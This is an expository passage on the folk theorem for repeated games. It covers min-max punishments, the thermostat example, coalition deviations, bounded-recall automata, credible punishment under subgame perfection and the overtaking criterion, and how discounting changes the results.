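Her gain peaks at two units after round 3 and is gone after round 4. From then on she loses one unit per round on average. She can get the same gain later by defecting in the second-to-last round of a game that ends with a complete cycle, but she can never gain more than two units. The best deviation thus adds at most 2/T to her average, so 200 rounds are enough for ε = 0.01. The general bound of 12/T for this path is looser and would require 1200 rounds.

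### Payoffs exactly at the min-max level

The quadrilateral includes all its edges, even those where at least one player gets no more than the punishment would leave him. Such a punishment may seem too weak to deter anyone. At the corner (11/3, 1), the players repeat the cycle (C, C), (D, C), (D, C), which pays player 2 3, 0 and 0. If she defects in the first round, she gets 4 and then 1 in every later round, so her total after T rounds is T + 3. On the path, her total is T at the end of every cycle. Defecting therefore puts her three units ahead at the end of each cycle, however long play continues.

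She never loses this gain to the punishment, because the path and the punishment both give her an average of 1. In the formula for the total gain, x_i − v_i is zero, so the middle term vanishes. But the gain doesn't grow, so it adds only 3/T to her average. Edge payoffs count as equilibrium payoffs because a uniform equilibrium only has to deter gains that stay noticeable in the long-run average.

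In some games, the construction works only because of this tolerance. In matching pennies, (0, 0) is the only vector that meets both conditions. The players can reach it if player 1 always shows heads and player 2 shows heads in odd rounds and tails in even rounds, so that they take turns winning. Player 2 knows in round 1 that she will lose and could win by showing tails. If she does, player 1 tosses a coin in every later round, so she averages 0 from then on and gains at most two units in total. A predictable sequence can thus be part of a uniform equilibrium, even though both players must randomize in the game's only one-shot equilibrium.

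### When the punishment is random

The bound on the gain applies to expected payoffs, which is all the definition of uniform equilibrium requires. But if the punishers use mixed strategies, a deviator may get lucky and, in matching pennies for example, win 60 of the first 100 punishment rounds. Ideally, we would also know that luck cannot offset the punishment in the long run.

Sorin shows this with the law of large numbers. If the deviator plays an action in infinitely many punishment rounds, his average payoff over those rounds converges with probability one to the action's expected payoff against the punishers' mixed actions. These mixed actions are chosen so that this expected payoff is at most v_i. If he plays an action in only finitely many punishment rounds, their share of all punishment rounds tends to zero. His overall average is a weighted mean of the averages for his different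 actions, so with probability one its upper limit is at most v_i.

The deviator chooses when to use each action, knowing all past draws. This doesn't help him because the punishers' next draws are independent of the past, just as knowing past spins of a fair roulette wheel doesn't help a gambler choose which spins to bet on.

By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, the probability that his average over N punishment rounds exceeds v_i by η or more is at most exp(−2Nη²/R_i²), whatever strategy he uses. In matching pennies R_i is 2, so the chance that he averages 0.05 or more over 10,000 rounds is below four in a million.

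### A very large set of equilibria

Renault and Tomala describe the folk theorem as an "everything is possible" result. Sorin remarks that the set of equilibrium payoffs seems too large, since it even includes the vector that gives every player only his min-max level. The stage game determines how much the theorem excludes. The theorem allows a single payoff vector in matching pennies and two thirds of the feasible set in the prisoner's dilemma.

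The situation is worse for somebody who wants to test a theory by watching people play. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, points out that nobody observes the average payoff of an infinite game. An observer sees only finitely many rounds, and these have no effect on the long-run average. Suppose that in the dilemma player 1 cooperates and player 2 defects for 1000 rounds, after which both cooperate forever, and that each responds to any departure from this plan by defecting forever. Player 1 gets 0 in each of the first 1000 rounds, although he could secure 1. If he defected from the start, he would be 1000 units ahead after round 1000, but he would then lose two units in every round, and the advantage would be gone by round 1500. The plan is a uniform equilibrium, yet to someone who sees only the first 1000 rounds, player 1 seems not to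 understand his own interests.

Rasmusen proves that any finite sequence of actions can begin a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the players are patient enough and each can be threatened with a worse equilibrium. He concludes that "nothing can be excluded", but still considers the result useful to economists as a warning. Modellers who explain behaviour as an equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game have explained very little until they give a reason why the players should be in that equilibrium rather than one of the countless others.

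### The thermostat game

Jessica Taylor (2023), in *Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the problem with a game whose players have no conflict of interest. A hundred prisoners sit in cages, each with a dial that goes from 30 to 100. In every round, the temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of the hundred dials. Each prisoner's payoff is minus the temperature, so everybody wants it as low as possible. Their bodies repair themselves, so nobody dies of the heat.

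If the prisoners play only once, each should set his dial to 30, whatever the others do, and the temperature is a pleasant 30 degrees. In the repeated game, however, the temperature can stay at 99 degrees forever.

To see why, consider the harshest punishment. The others set their dials to 100, and the target's best reply is 30. The temperature is then

(99 · 100 + 30) / 100 = 99.3.

The min-max level is therefore −99.3. If everyone chooses 99, everyone gets −99, which is feasible and slightly better than −99.3, so it is an equilibrium payoff by the folk theorem. A prisoner who turns his dial from 99 to 30 lowers the temperature by 0.69 degrees for one round. The others then turn theirs to 100, and he suffers an extra 0.3 degrees in every later round. After three rounds of punishment, he is worse off than if he had left his dial at 99.

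Taylor's prisoners use a milder punishment that lasts only one round. They all choose 99, but if anyone's dial was too low in the previous round, they all choose 100. A prisoner who chooses 30 once and then follows the rule again gets 98.31 degrees and then 100, instead of 99 in both rounds. A dial below 100 during the punishment also counts as too low and leads to another round at 100. Several readers of the dialogue asked why anyone would punish a person for making everybody more comfortable. They were asking whether the threat is credible, which the theorem for Nash equilibria does not address.

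A follow-up post, *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”*, points out that 99 degrees is not special. It gives the possible range as 30 to 100, which is slightly too wide, because any prisoner can keep the average at or below 99.3 by always choosing 30. The equilibrium temperatures run from 30 to 99.3, which is 99% of the feasible range.

The range is wide because each prisoner controls only a hundredth of the temperature. With n prisoners, the worst temperature they can sustain is 100 − 70/n degrees. This is 93 for ten prisoners and 65 for two, and a single prisoner would choose 30. In a larger group, each prisoner can do less to lower the temperature, so the group can impose a worse outcome on all its members.

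One reader objected that the payoffs are unrealistic because 99 and 99.3 degrees hardly differ, while 99 and 40 differ hugely. The conclusion still holds as long as 99.3 is at all worse than 99, because a deviator gains once and loses a little in every later round. A smaller difference only means that the punishment takes longer to cancel the gain.

### What can be enforced and what will happen

The folk theorem describes which arrangements can persist once everyone expects them. In the thermostat game, 99 degrees can persist because a person who expects the others to play this way has no reason to do something else. The theorem doesn't explain how players came to expect this, and players who start without any expectations would have no reason to settle on 99. The game doesn't refute the theorem, because the theorem doesn't predict that players will end up at 99 degrees.

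A large set of equilibria is desirable for this purpose. A court-enforced contract would also let the prisoners agree on 99 degrees, but people don't consider it a flaw in contract law that it permits foolish contracts. Even 99 degrees for everyone is "cooperative" in Aumann's broad sense, because no prisoner can guarantee himself anything better.

In his Nobel lecture, Aumann illustrates the idea that "Repetition Enables Cooperation" with a game between Rowena, who divides some money, and Colin, who can accept or destroy it. If Rowena divides evenly, each gets 10. If she is greedy, she gets 100 and Colin gets 1. If Colin destroys the money, both get nothing. Played once, the game ends with (100, 1), because Rowena prefers to be greedy and Colin prefers 1 to nothing. In the repeated game, Colin can threaten to destroy the money forever after a greedy division, and this threat sustains (10,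 10).

Rowena's min-max level is 0 and Colin's is 1, so the equilibrium payoffs form the triangle with corners (1, 1), (10, 10) and (100, 1). The triangle includes the payoffs from the even division, from the greedy one, and from a plan under which both get 1 on average because Colin destroys the money nine times out of ten. The theorem allows all three outcomes but gives no reason to expect one rather than another.

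A norm under which everyone suffers can be just as stable as a good one if people punish those who break it. So the theorem doesn't imply Aumann's further claim in the lecture that people have evolved norms that are by and large successful, even optimal, though that may be true of many norms.

The distinction between enforcing and predicting answers the charge that the theorem is absurd, but not Rasmusen's complaint, because an economist who wants to know what two firms will charge next year still needs a way to choose among the equilibria. Aumann himself says that cooperative game theory needs a way to choose among the possible outcomes as well as a list of them.

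### Deviations by groups

Two prisoners acting together can break the arrangement at 99 degrees. If they both choose 30, the temperature is at most 98.6, even if all the others punish them by choosing 100, so they are better off than before. *Milder temperature makes a hell stable* also argues that the equilibrium at 99 is not robust. A reader of Taylor's dialogue noted that at 98 degrees it takes three rebels. In general, k rebels can bring the temperature down to 100 − 0.7k or less, so it takes about 72 of them to break an arrangement at 50 degrees.

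Strong equilibrium, the concept from Aumann's 1959 paper, rules out arrangements that such a group can upset. In the thermostat game, this leaves only 30 degrees, because all hundred prisoners could jointly move to 30 from any higher temperature.

Aumann (1960), in *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information*, explains the idea behind the concept. If a long sequence of plays settles into a steady state, no group of players should be able to improve on that state for all its members, because otherwise they would move away from it.

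Sorin's proof that the payoffs of such steady states form the β-core closely follows the proof of the folk theorem, with similar limits for groups replacing the min-max levels. The players follow a path with the desired average, and if a group departs from it, the remaining players switch to a joint action that ensures at least one member of the group gets no more than the path would have given them. Such an action exists for every group if the payoff vector is in the β-core. If it isn't, some group has a profitable reply to everything the others can do, and it can use these replies round after round.

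An example from Aumann's 1960 paper shows how strong equilibrium narrows the set of payoffs in a two-player game. Player 1 can go right, which ends the stage game with (2, 1), or left. If he goes left, player 2 chooses between (6, 0) and (0, 6). Player 1 can secure 2 and player 2 can secure 1. The folk theorem allows every payoff in the triangle with corners (2, 1), (5, 1) and (2, 4). Strong equilibrium allows only the edge between (5, 1) and (2, 4), where the payoffs add up to 6, because at any other point in the triangle both players could gain by changing their strategies together. No single outcome of the stage game lies on this edge, but the players can average (3, 3) by alternating between (6, 0) and (0, 6).

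In the dilemma, requiring strong equilibrium similarly reduces the quadrilateral to its two outer edges, which run from (1, 11/3) through (3, 3) to (11/3, 1). In two-player games, this requirement removes the inefficient equilibria but does not determine how the players divide the benefits.

With three or more players, requiring that no coalition can deviate in a way that benefits all its members may rule out every equilibrium. Suppose three players divide one unit in every round, and any two of them can impose a division. Whatever the average shares are, some two players together get at most 2/3. Those two can take the whole unit and split it so that both are better off, so the game has no strong equilibrium.

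A more fundamental problem is the assumption that a deviating group can commit to a permanent plan. Ali and Liu (2019) drop this assumption in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*. In their main example, Ann, Bella and Carol decide every month which two of them will share a room. Each gets a payoff of 3 with her favourite roommate, 2 with the other one, and 1 if she is left out. Ann's favourite is Bella, Bella's is Carol, and Carol's is Ann.

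In a strong equilibrium, Ann, Bella and Carol must each average 2. Suppose Carol gets less than 2. She can then propose to Bella that they share a room forever, which gives Carol 2 and Bella 3. Bella gains too, because she could have averaged 3 before only by always living with Carol, and Carol would then have had 2. The same argument applies to Ann and Bella, because each is also somebody's favourite. The three payoffs never add up to more than 6, so each player gets exactly 2, which they can achieve by rotating through the three pairs. Here strong equilibrium selects a single payoff vector from a large set.

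Ali and Liu let groups deviate as well, but each member considers what will happen afterwards when deciding whether to join, and nobody can promise to stay in the group. Suppose Ann and Bella always share a room, which gives Carol only 1. Bella and Carol could both gain this month by moving in together. But the players expect that Ann and Carol would then live together from next month on, and Carol would not stay with Bella because she prefers Ann. Bella would gain one unit once and lose one in every later month, so she refuses. Ann and Bella can therefore share a room forever if the discount factor is at least 1/2.

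*Coalitions in Repeated Games* shows that a group can withstand punishment only if its members' interests are very closely aligned. Otherwise the players can break up the group by threatening a particular member, and nearly all feasible and individually rational payoffs remain possible. If all players have the same interests, only the efficient outcome is possible. The players in the thermostat game all have the same interests, so the temperature falls to 30 degrees even if the rebels cannot commit themselves.

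This considerably weakens the case for strong equilibrium as a general way to narrow the set. The folk theorem is interesting mainly because it explains how agreements can last without outside enforcement. If players can't bind each other to the original agreement, it is hard to see why a group that breaks it should be able to bind its own members.

### Doubts about a forgetful opponent

Another way to narrow the set is to make the players slightly unsure about each other. *Cooperation and Bounded Recall* (Aumann and Sorin, 1989) studies two-player games with common interests, in which one payoff pair is better for both players than every other. The earlier coordination game is an example, since coordinating on A gives both players 2 and coordinating on B gives them only 1. The folk theorem allows each player any average payoff from the min-max level of 2/3 up to 2, so choosing B forever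 can be an equilibrium, although both players would prefer A.

Suppose each player believes that the other is almost certainly rational, but with a small probability is an automaton that follows a fixed rule. The automaton has bounded recall, so its action depends only on the opponent's last few actions. The players give some probability to every automaton that always plays the same action. Aumann and Sorin prove that if the probability of an automaton is small enough and the game is long enough, equilibria in pure strategies exist, and all of them have payoffs close to the best pair. The result also holds for discounted games with patient players.

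In the coordination game, the argument is roughly as follows. Suppose there is a pure equilibrium in which both players always choose B, and player 1 deviates by always choosing A. Player 2 knows that a rational player 1 would have chosen B, so she concludes in the first round that she is facing an automaton. She then benefits from finding out which one, by trying different actions and watching how it responds. This takes a limited number of rounds, and it can't do lasting harm, because the automaton soon forgets what she did. She discovers that player 1 always plays A, and her best reply is to play A too. Player 1 then gets 2 instead of 1 in almost every round, so the original strategies were not an equilibrium.

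This result is stronger than earlier ones of its kind because it doesn't assume the cooperative behaviour at the start. In 1982, David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson obtained cooperation in a long but finite prisoner's dilemma by assuming a small chance that one player always copies the other's previous action. As Aumann and Sorin note, Fudenberg and Maskin later showed that a different automaton can support any other feasible and individually rational payoff in the same way. The 1989 theorem allows many kinds of automaton, including ones that always choose B, and the players themselves single out the helpful one by imitating it.

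The theorem applies only to games with common interests, which rules out the prisoner's dilemma, since (3, 3) is not better for both players than (4, 0). Suppose two players want to coordinate, but one outcome gives them (2, 1) and the other gives them (1, 2). Each could pretend to be an automaton that insists on his favourite, and the other would have to give in. They can't both succeed, and if the automata can remember at least one round, the game with doubts has no pure equilibrium. Aumann and Sorin conjecture that something similar happens whenever no outcome is at least as good for both players as every other.

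The result also fails when players have long memories. Aumann and Sorin describe a game in which the best outcome gives each player 3 and a worse equilibrium gives each 2. Player 1 might be an automaton that begins with the action leading to 3 but, if player 2 ever responds in kind, switches permanently to an action that gives both players nothing. If player 2 considers this automaton likely enough compared with a friendly one, she will not risk responding in kind, and both players keep getting 2. This threat is as perverse as the one in the thermostat game, because it punishes a player for doing what would help both.

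The theorem also doesn't extend to three or more players. Two players can use each other's actions as a record of past play and so keep punishing the third, even if each remembers only a few rounds. The theorem therefore doesn't help the hundred prisoners. With two prisoners, who could otherwise sustain any temperature up to 65 degrees, the average temperature would be close to 30 in every pure equilibrium of a long enough game with small enough doubts.

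Even for two players, the restriction to pure equilibria is essential. Aumann and Sorin take a game in which both players get 1 if they choose top and left, and 0 otherwise. If the players randomise in the first round, an unexpected action no longer proves that the opponent is an automaton, so pretending to be one is much less persuasive. Aumann and Sorin construct a mixed equilibrium in which the players average about 3/4. They also find that as the doubts shrink and the game gets longer, the mixed equilibrium payoffs fill the interval from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which is the set the folk theorem gives for the game without doubts.

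## How punishment is made credible

The strategies in the proof punish a deviator forever. Whether the other players would want to do this matters only after a deviation, and in a Nash equilibrium nobody deviates. Take Aumann's game, in which Rowena divides some money and Colin accepts or destroys it, and suppose they choose simultaneously.

| | Colin: accept | Colin: destroy |
|---|---|---|
| **Rowena: even** | (10, 10) | (0, 0) |
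| **Rowena: greedy** | (100, 1) | (0, 0) |

Colin threatens to destroy the money forever if Rowena is ever greedy. If she is greedy anyway and Colin carries out his threat, he gets nothing in every later round. He would rather stop, because accepting would give him at least 1 in each round, whatever Rowena does. Threatening to revert to the stage game's only equilibrium would not deter Rowena, because that equilibrium is the greedy division, which she wants.

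Subgame perfection excludes such threats because it requires the strategies to form an equilibrium in every subgame (the play that follows a given history). Colin's permanent threat does not meet this requirement after any history in which Rowena has just been greedy for the first time.

### Punishing for a limited time

Aumann and Shapley showed that players can make the threat credible by ending the punishment. Under a simple rule given by Sorin, if a player deviates in round n, the others hold him to his min-max level until his average payoff is within 1/n of the target, and then everyone returns to the main path. Players ignore any deviations during the punishment.

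Suppose the target is (10, 10) and Rowena is greedy in round n. Her total is then 10(n − 1) + 100 = 10n + 90. If Colin destroys the money in the next k rounds, her average falls to

(10n + 90) / (n + k).

After eight rounds of punishment, her average payoff is still more than 10 + 1/n. After nine, it is exactly 10, so the punishment lasts nine rounds, however late she deviates. If she deviates again each time Colin returns to the main path, she gets 100 once every ten rounds, which also averages 10.

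The tolerance has to shrink as n grows. If Colin always stopped punishing once Rowena's average was within 0.5 of the target, she could keep it near 10.5 forever. Under the 1/n rule, the tolerance is smaller each time she deviates, so her average cannot stay above 10 by any fixed amount.

Colin gets nothing for nine rounds, but finitely many rounds have no effect on a long-run average. His average is 10 whether he punishes or not, so he has no reason to refuse.

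The players should fix the length of the punishment when it begins, by calculating how long it would take to lower the deviator's average payoff if the punishers did their part. If they instead waited for the deviator's actual average to fall, a punisher could prolong the phase indefinitely by never punishing. In some games a punisher would want to do this, because not punishing in this phase gives him more than he gets on the main path.

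With this precaution, the argument works for every feasible vector x that gives each player i at least v_i. After any history, the players return to the main path within finitely many rounds, so their long-run average payoffs are x in every subgame, and no player gains by deviating or loses by punishing. Every payoff vector in the folk theorem is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium payoff. There are no others, because every subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

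### Punishing the punishers

Colin gives up nine even divisions, worth 90 units, to punish Rowena. Under the average criterion, this doesn't lower his payoff, and neither would a punishment that lasted nine million rounds. He is therefore indifferent between punishing her and not, which is only a weak reason to expect him to give up the money.

Rubinstein responded by also proving the theorem under the overtaking criterion, which compares running totals and therefore counts finite losses. Under this criterion, Colin needs a reason to punish. According to the proof sketch in Fudenberg and Maskin, the players give him one by threatening to punish anyone who fails to punish.

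Suppose Rowena keeps dividing greedily while Colin is supposed to destroy the money. If he accepts in the first of the nine rounds, he gets 1. Rowena then punishes him with nine more greedy divisions, which give him at most 1 each, before both return to the even division. He therefore has at most 10 after ten rounds. Carrying out the punishment would also have given him 10, from nine rounds with nothing and one even division, so he gains nothing by shirking. To make every deviation cause a strict loss, the players can punish Rowena for ten rounds and Colin for eleven.

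In Sorin's interpretation of the theorem, players carry out a punishment either because it does not hurt them or because they would face a more severe one if they refused. Rowena gets 100 in every round in which she punishes Colin, so no further threats are necessary.

Sometimes every punishment hurts the punisher. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which each player chooses between two actions, here called mild and harsh.

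| | Player 2: mild | Player 2: harsh |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: mild** | (1, 1) | (0, −2) |
| **Player 1: harsh** | (−2, 0) | (−1, −1) |

A player can hold the other's payoff to 0 by being harsh, but gets −2 himself. Suppose a public lottery selects whether both should be mild, with probability 3/4, or both harsh, with probability 1/4. Each player then expects 1/2 per round. A player who is mild when both should be harsh gets 0 instead of −1. Two rounds of punishment cancel this gain of 1, since each lowers his expected payoff by 1/2.

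The punisher has much more to lose. Let t_1 be the length of the punishment he is supposed to carry out, and t_2 the length of the one he faces if he refuses. Over the next t_2 + 1 rounds, he expects

−2t_1 + (t_2 + 1 − t_1)/2

if he does his duty. If he is mild in the first round instead, he gets 1 and then nothing for t_2 rounds. Punishing is at least as good for him if

t_2 ≥ 5t_1 + 1.

With t_1 = 2, he must face 11 rounds of punishment. The other player must then carry out those 11 rounds, and will do so only if refusing would bring 56 rounds of punishment. The next punishment lasts 281 rounds. As Fudenberg and Maskin note, the lengths grow roughly like a geometric series. They grow faster when the target is closer to the min-max level. With a target of 0.1 instead of 0.5, each punishment must be more than 21 times as long as the one before.

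The players reach the 281-round punishment only after a deviation and three successive refusals to punish. Any history contains only finitely many refusals, so every punishment is finite, but the lengths have no upper bound. Unbounded lengths are not a problem as long as all rounds count equally. With discounting, distant rounds count for little, and players may have to reward punishers instead.

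The same kind of threat explains why a prisoner in the thermostat game would punish someone for cooling the room, since refusing would bring another round at 100 degrees.

### Payoffs at the edge of the set

Under the overtaking criterion, a punishment must cancel the whole gain from a deviation, which is possible only if the deviator gets less during the punishment than on the main path. Rubinstein's theorem for this criterion therefore covers the feasible vectors that give every player strictly more than v_i. Fudenberg and Maskin point out that the average criterion allows more, because a deviation is profitable under it only if the player gains in infinitely many rounds. The theorem for averages therefore also covers feasible vectors that give some players exactly v_i and the rest more. Some statements of the theorem without discounting still leave these vectors out, including the one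 in Gossner's *The Folk Theorem for Finitely Repeated Games with Mixed Strategies* (1995).

At the corner (11/3, 1) of the prisoner's dilemma, player 2 gains three units by defecting at the start of a cycle, and she keeps them through the punishment. If she defects in round n, her average after T rounds is 1 + 3/T, which falls to within 1/n of her target of 1 when T = 3n. If she defects in round 100, the players therefore punish her for 200 rounds, until round 300.

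When the players return to the cycle, the one who deviated still has her three extra units of payoff. These units don't change her long-run average payoff, but under the overtaking criterion they are a permanent gain, so the cycle is no longer an equilibrium path.

Some edge payoffs are still equilibrium payoffs under the overtaking criterion. In the prisoner's dilemma, permanent mutual defection is still an equilibrium, with payoffs (1, 1). In matching pennies, taking turns winning is no longer an equilibrium, because the player due to lose first could win that round and keep the gain. Tossing the coins in every round is still an equilibrium, and it gives both players an expected payoff of 0.

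### Punishers who have to toss coins

Holding a player to v_i may require a punisher to use a mixed action, but the other players see only the action the punisher takes. In the following game, player 1 has the payoffs of matching pennies, but player 2 does not.

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | (1, 3) | (−1, 2) |
| **Player 1: tails** | (−1, 1) | (1, 0) |

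Player 2 can hold player 1's payoff to 0 only by tossing a fair coin to choose between heads and tails. But heads always gives her a payoff one unit higher than tails, so she would rather play heads every time and claim that the coin landed that way.

The early proofs avoided this problem. Fudenberg and Maskin report that Aumann and Shapley, as well as Rubinstein, assumed either that players can observe each other's past mixed actions or that they use only pure ones. The first assumption fits situations where players can later inspect the coins or dice that others used to randomize. The second would raise player 1's punishment level in this game from 0 to 1, as in ordinary matching pennies.

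Neither assumption is necessary when payoffs are long-run averages. Fudenberg and Maskin (1991) explain that a finite punishment is enough to deter the original deviation, and that a punisher who cheats during this time gains in only finitely many rounds, so nobody has to detect the cheating.

Players who want to punish a shirking punisher need a statistical test, as Sorin remarks. Suppose player 2 is supposed to toss a coin in each of 100 rounds, and player 1 treats more than 65 heads as proof of cheating. An honest player 2 fails this test less than one time in a thousand. She fails if she shows heads in every round, but she can always pass by showing exactly 65 heads, which gives her 15 units more than she would expect from honest tosses.

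Longer tests reduce this gain per round but not in total. For 10,000 rounds, a limit of 5155 heads gives about the same risk of a false alarm. Player 2 can then gain 155 units, or 0.0155 per round instead of 0.15. Such tests work well for averages, where only the gain per round matters, but under overtaking they leave the punisher a reason to cheat.

False alarms are the other difficulty. Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) study them in *Test-then-Punish*, for discounted games in which the players agree to randomize even while they cooperate, and punish forever once a test fails. One of their tests runs continuously and keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit, but it deters only deviators who use the same wrong probabilities in every round, and it yields only a Nash equilibrium. Another test checks blocks of fixed length separately. It deters all deviations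 and yields a form of subgame perfection that disregards very unlikely histories, but it does not limit the overall risk of a false alarm.

In their 1986 paper, Fudenberg and Maskin found a way to do without tests. They let a punisher's later payoffs depend on her actions during the punishment, so that she is indifferent among all the actions she is supposed to mix. In the example, the players would choose a later path that gives player 2 one unit less for each time she showed heads. She then gets the same total from 40 heads as from 60, so she is willing to toss the coin. If a punisher takes an action she should never take, everyone sees it, and the others can punish her in the usual way.

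They developed this method for discounted games, but note that it also proves the theorem without discounting when players observe only actions. The method doesn't assume that players can see each other's randomization, but it requires the later payoffs to be exact. If they were only approximately right, the punisher would strictly prefer one of her actions and would stop mixing. The 1986 proof used public lotteries to produce the exact payoffs, and the 1991 paper showed that fixed sequences of outcomes can do so too.

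Compensation that is exactly right for one discount factor is wrong for another, so strategies that remain subgame-perfect for all discount factors close enough to 1 cannot rely on it. Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* that punishers using such strategies must be indifferent within each round, without any later compensation. In one of their examples, this requirement raises a player's punishment level from 1/2 to 3/4, compared with 1 for pure punishments. Fudenberg and Maskin's construction is thus convincing only if the players know their discount factors precisely, whereas Aumann and Shapley's limited punishments do not require such knowledge.

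### The horizon in each subgame

The definition of uniform equilibrium requires a horizon T_0, counted from the start of the game, beyond which no deviation gains more than ε on average. Under the 1/n rule, the same T_0 does not work in every subgame when counted from the start of the subgame, because the punishments can become arbitrarily long.

Suppose Rowena is greedy in round 1 and Colin fails to punish her, so that she gets 100 in each of the next nine rounds. If she is greedy again in round 11, her total is 1100, and Colin must punish her for 99 rounds to bring her average back to 10. If he fails to punish her again and she is greedy once more, the next punishment lasts 999 rounds.

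At the start of a punishment of k rounds, Colin can gain k units by accepting greedy divisions instead of destroying the money. Over T rounds, this adds k/T to his average. To keep this increase within ε = 0.1, T must be at least 90 if k is 9, and at least 9990 if k is 999. Since k has no upper bound, no single T_0 works for all subgames.

In *Uniform Folk Theorems in Repeated Anonymous Random Matching Games* (2013), Deb, González Díaz and Renault define a strongly uniform equilibrium as one that is approximately optimal after every history, with a T_0 that may depend on the history. They prove that this stricter concept has the same equilibrium payoffs as uniform equilibrium in every repeated game with finitely many players, actions and signals. In their main application, members of large communities meet at random and play in blocks of increasing length. Anyone who sees a deviation punishes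 until the end of the block, and then everyone starts afresh. Because later blocks are longer, T_0 may have to be larger after later histories.

If the target gives every player i strictly more than v_i, the players can use the same punishment length after every deviation. They choose a main path on which each player's running total stays within a fixed distance of what the target would give, and a punishment long enough to cancel the largest possible gain from one deviation. After the punishment, they resume the path where they left it. No player can then gain more than a fixed total K by deviating in any subgame, so T_0 = K/ε works in all of them. In Rowena and Colin's game, nine rounds of punishment are always enough, and K is 90.

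This does not work at the edge of the set. At the corner (11/3, 1) in the dilemma, no punishment cancels player 2's gain of three units. If all punishments had the same length, she could gain three more units after each one and raise her long-run average, so the punishments there have to grow longer as the game goes on.

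## What changes when the future is discounted

In a uniform equilibrium, players can ignore any gain that vanishes in the long-run average. If the discount factor δ is fixed below 1 and players optimise exactly, the current round has weight 1 − δ in a player's discounted average and all later rounds together have weight δ. The players must therefore deter even a gain in a single round.

Suppose that in some round player i gets y if he follows the plan and b if he deviates, and that following the plan gives him an average of c from the next round on. If the others respond to a deviation by holding him to v_i forever, he has no reason to deviate as long as

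(1 − δ)(b − y) ≤ δ(c − v_i).

### How much patience cooperation requires

If both players in the dilemma always cooperate, y and c are both 3, b is 4 and v_i is 1. The condition becomes 1 − δ ≤ 2δ, so permanent punishment sustains (3, 3) exactly when δ is at least 1/3. No other strategies can sustain (3, 3) at a lower δ, because only (C, C) gives the players a total of 6, so they have to cooperate in every round, and no punishment can hold a defector's payoff below 1.

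If δ is below 1/3, the players cannot sustain even occasional cooperation. Cooperating costs a player one unit and gives the other three, whatever the other does. A player will therefore cooperate only if he expects to gain at least as much from the other's later cooperation as his own present and future cooperation costs him. Let c_1 and c_2 be the largest discounted amounts of cooperation that players 1 and 2 provide in any equilibrium. Then c_1 ≤ 3δc_2 and c_2 ≤ 3δc_1. Since 3δ is less than 1, both must be zero, so (1, 1) is the only equilibrium payoff. At δ = 1/3, permanent cooperation becomes possible, and so does alternating between (D, C) and (C, D). Sorin worked out the equilibrium payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma at this value.

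Some main paths require more patience. The cycle (C, C), (C, C), (D, C) works only if δ is at least about 0.65, because player 2 would otherwise defect in the second round. The cycle (C, C), (D, C), (D, C), which gives long-run average payoffs of (11/3, 1), fails at every δ below 1. From the second round on, player 2 gets 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 3 and so on. Because the zeros come first, her discounted average is below 1, and she would rather defect at once.

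### The theorem for Nash equilibria

Very patient players can still come arbitrarily close to that corner. Sorin gives the general result:

**Theorem.** If the game has two players, or if some feasible vector gives every player i strictly more than v_i, then the set of Nash equilibrium payoffs of the discounted game converges to the set of feasible and individually rational vectors as δ approaches 1.

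The proof starts with any vector in this set, moved slightly towards one that gives every player i strictly more than v_i. The players follow a cycle whose average is close to the new vector and punish a deviator forever. As δ approaches 1, the left-hand side of the condition above shrinks to zero at every point in the cycle, while the right-hand side stays above some positive number.

Two-player games need no extra assumption. Suppose no feasible vector gives both players strictly more than their min-max levels, v_1 and v_2. If (v_1, v_2) is the only individually rational vector, every equilibrium must yield it. Otherwise some feasible vector gives one player, say player 2, more than v_2 and gives player 1 exactly v_1. No outcome can then give player 1 more than v_1, because a small step towards such an outcome would give both players strictly more than their levels. Since player 1 is already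 getting the most he can, the threat of punishment only has to deter player 2, who has something to lose.

### A third player who cannot act

With three players, two can be limited to their min-max levels while the third is not. Forges, Mertens and Neyman (1986), in *A counterexample to the folk theorem with discounting*, showed that the theorem can then fail. In the example Sorin gives, players 1 and 2 play a version of matching pennies. Player 3 has no choice to make, but the outcome affects his payoff, which the table lists last.

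| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: top** | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| **Player 1: bottom** | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |

The min-max levels of players 1, 2 and 3 are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Since the payoffs of players 1 and 2 always add up to 1, both get 1/2 in every feasible and individually rational vector. Player 3 can get anything from 0 to 1/2.

In the discounted game, players 1 and 2 can each secure 1/2 by tossing a fair coin in every round, so each gets exactly 1/2 in equilibrium. If player 1 chose top with a probability other than 1/2 in some round, player 2 could win that round with a probability above 1/2 and then toss a fair coin in every later round, which would give her more than 1/2 overall. The same holds with the roles reversed, so both must toss fair coins in every round. The four outcomes are then equally likely, and player 3 gets 1/4. The only equilibrium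 payoff is (1/2, 1/2, 1/4), however close δ is to 1.

The vector (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) is nevertheless a uniform equilibrium payoff. The players alternate between (bottom, left) and (bottom, right), and if anyone deviates, players 1 and 2 choose their actions by coin toss from then on. Player 1 is supposed to lose the first round, but if he plays top instead, he wins it and then averages 1/2. With δ = 0.99, this raises his discounted average from about 0.497 to 0.505. The gain shrinks to zero as δ approaches 1, so it is allowed in a uniform equilibrium, but it is positive at every δ below 1. No threat can deter him, because he can always secure 1/2, and the main path is worth no more than that. Players 1 and 2 could thus double player 3's payoff without lowering their own long-run averages, but they cannot do so in an equilibrium of the discounted game, where each player must optimise exactly.

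### Why escalating threats fail

Friedman's threat of reverting to a stage-game equilibrium remains credible under discounting. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players need no other threat, because permanent defection already holds both of them to their min-max payoffs. The Nash and subgame-perfect equilibrium payoffs are therefore the same at every δ. Fudenberg and Maskin (1990), in *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games*, give more general conditions under which the two sets of payoffs coincide for all δ above a computable bound.

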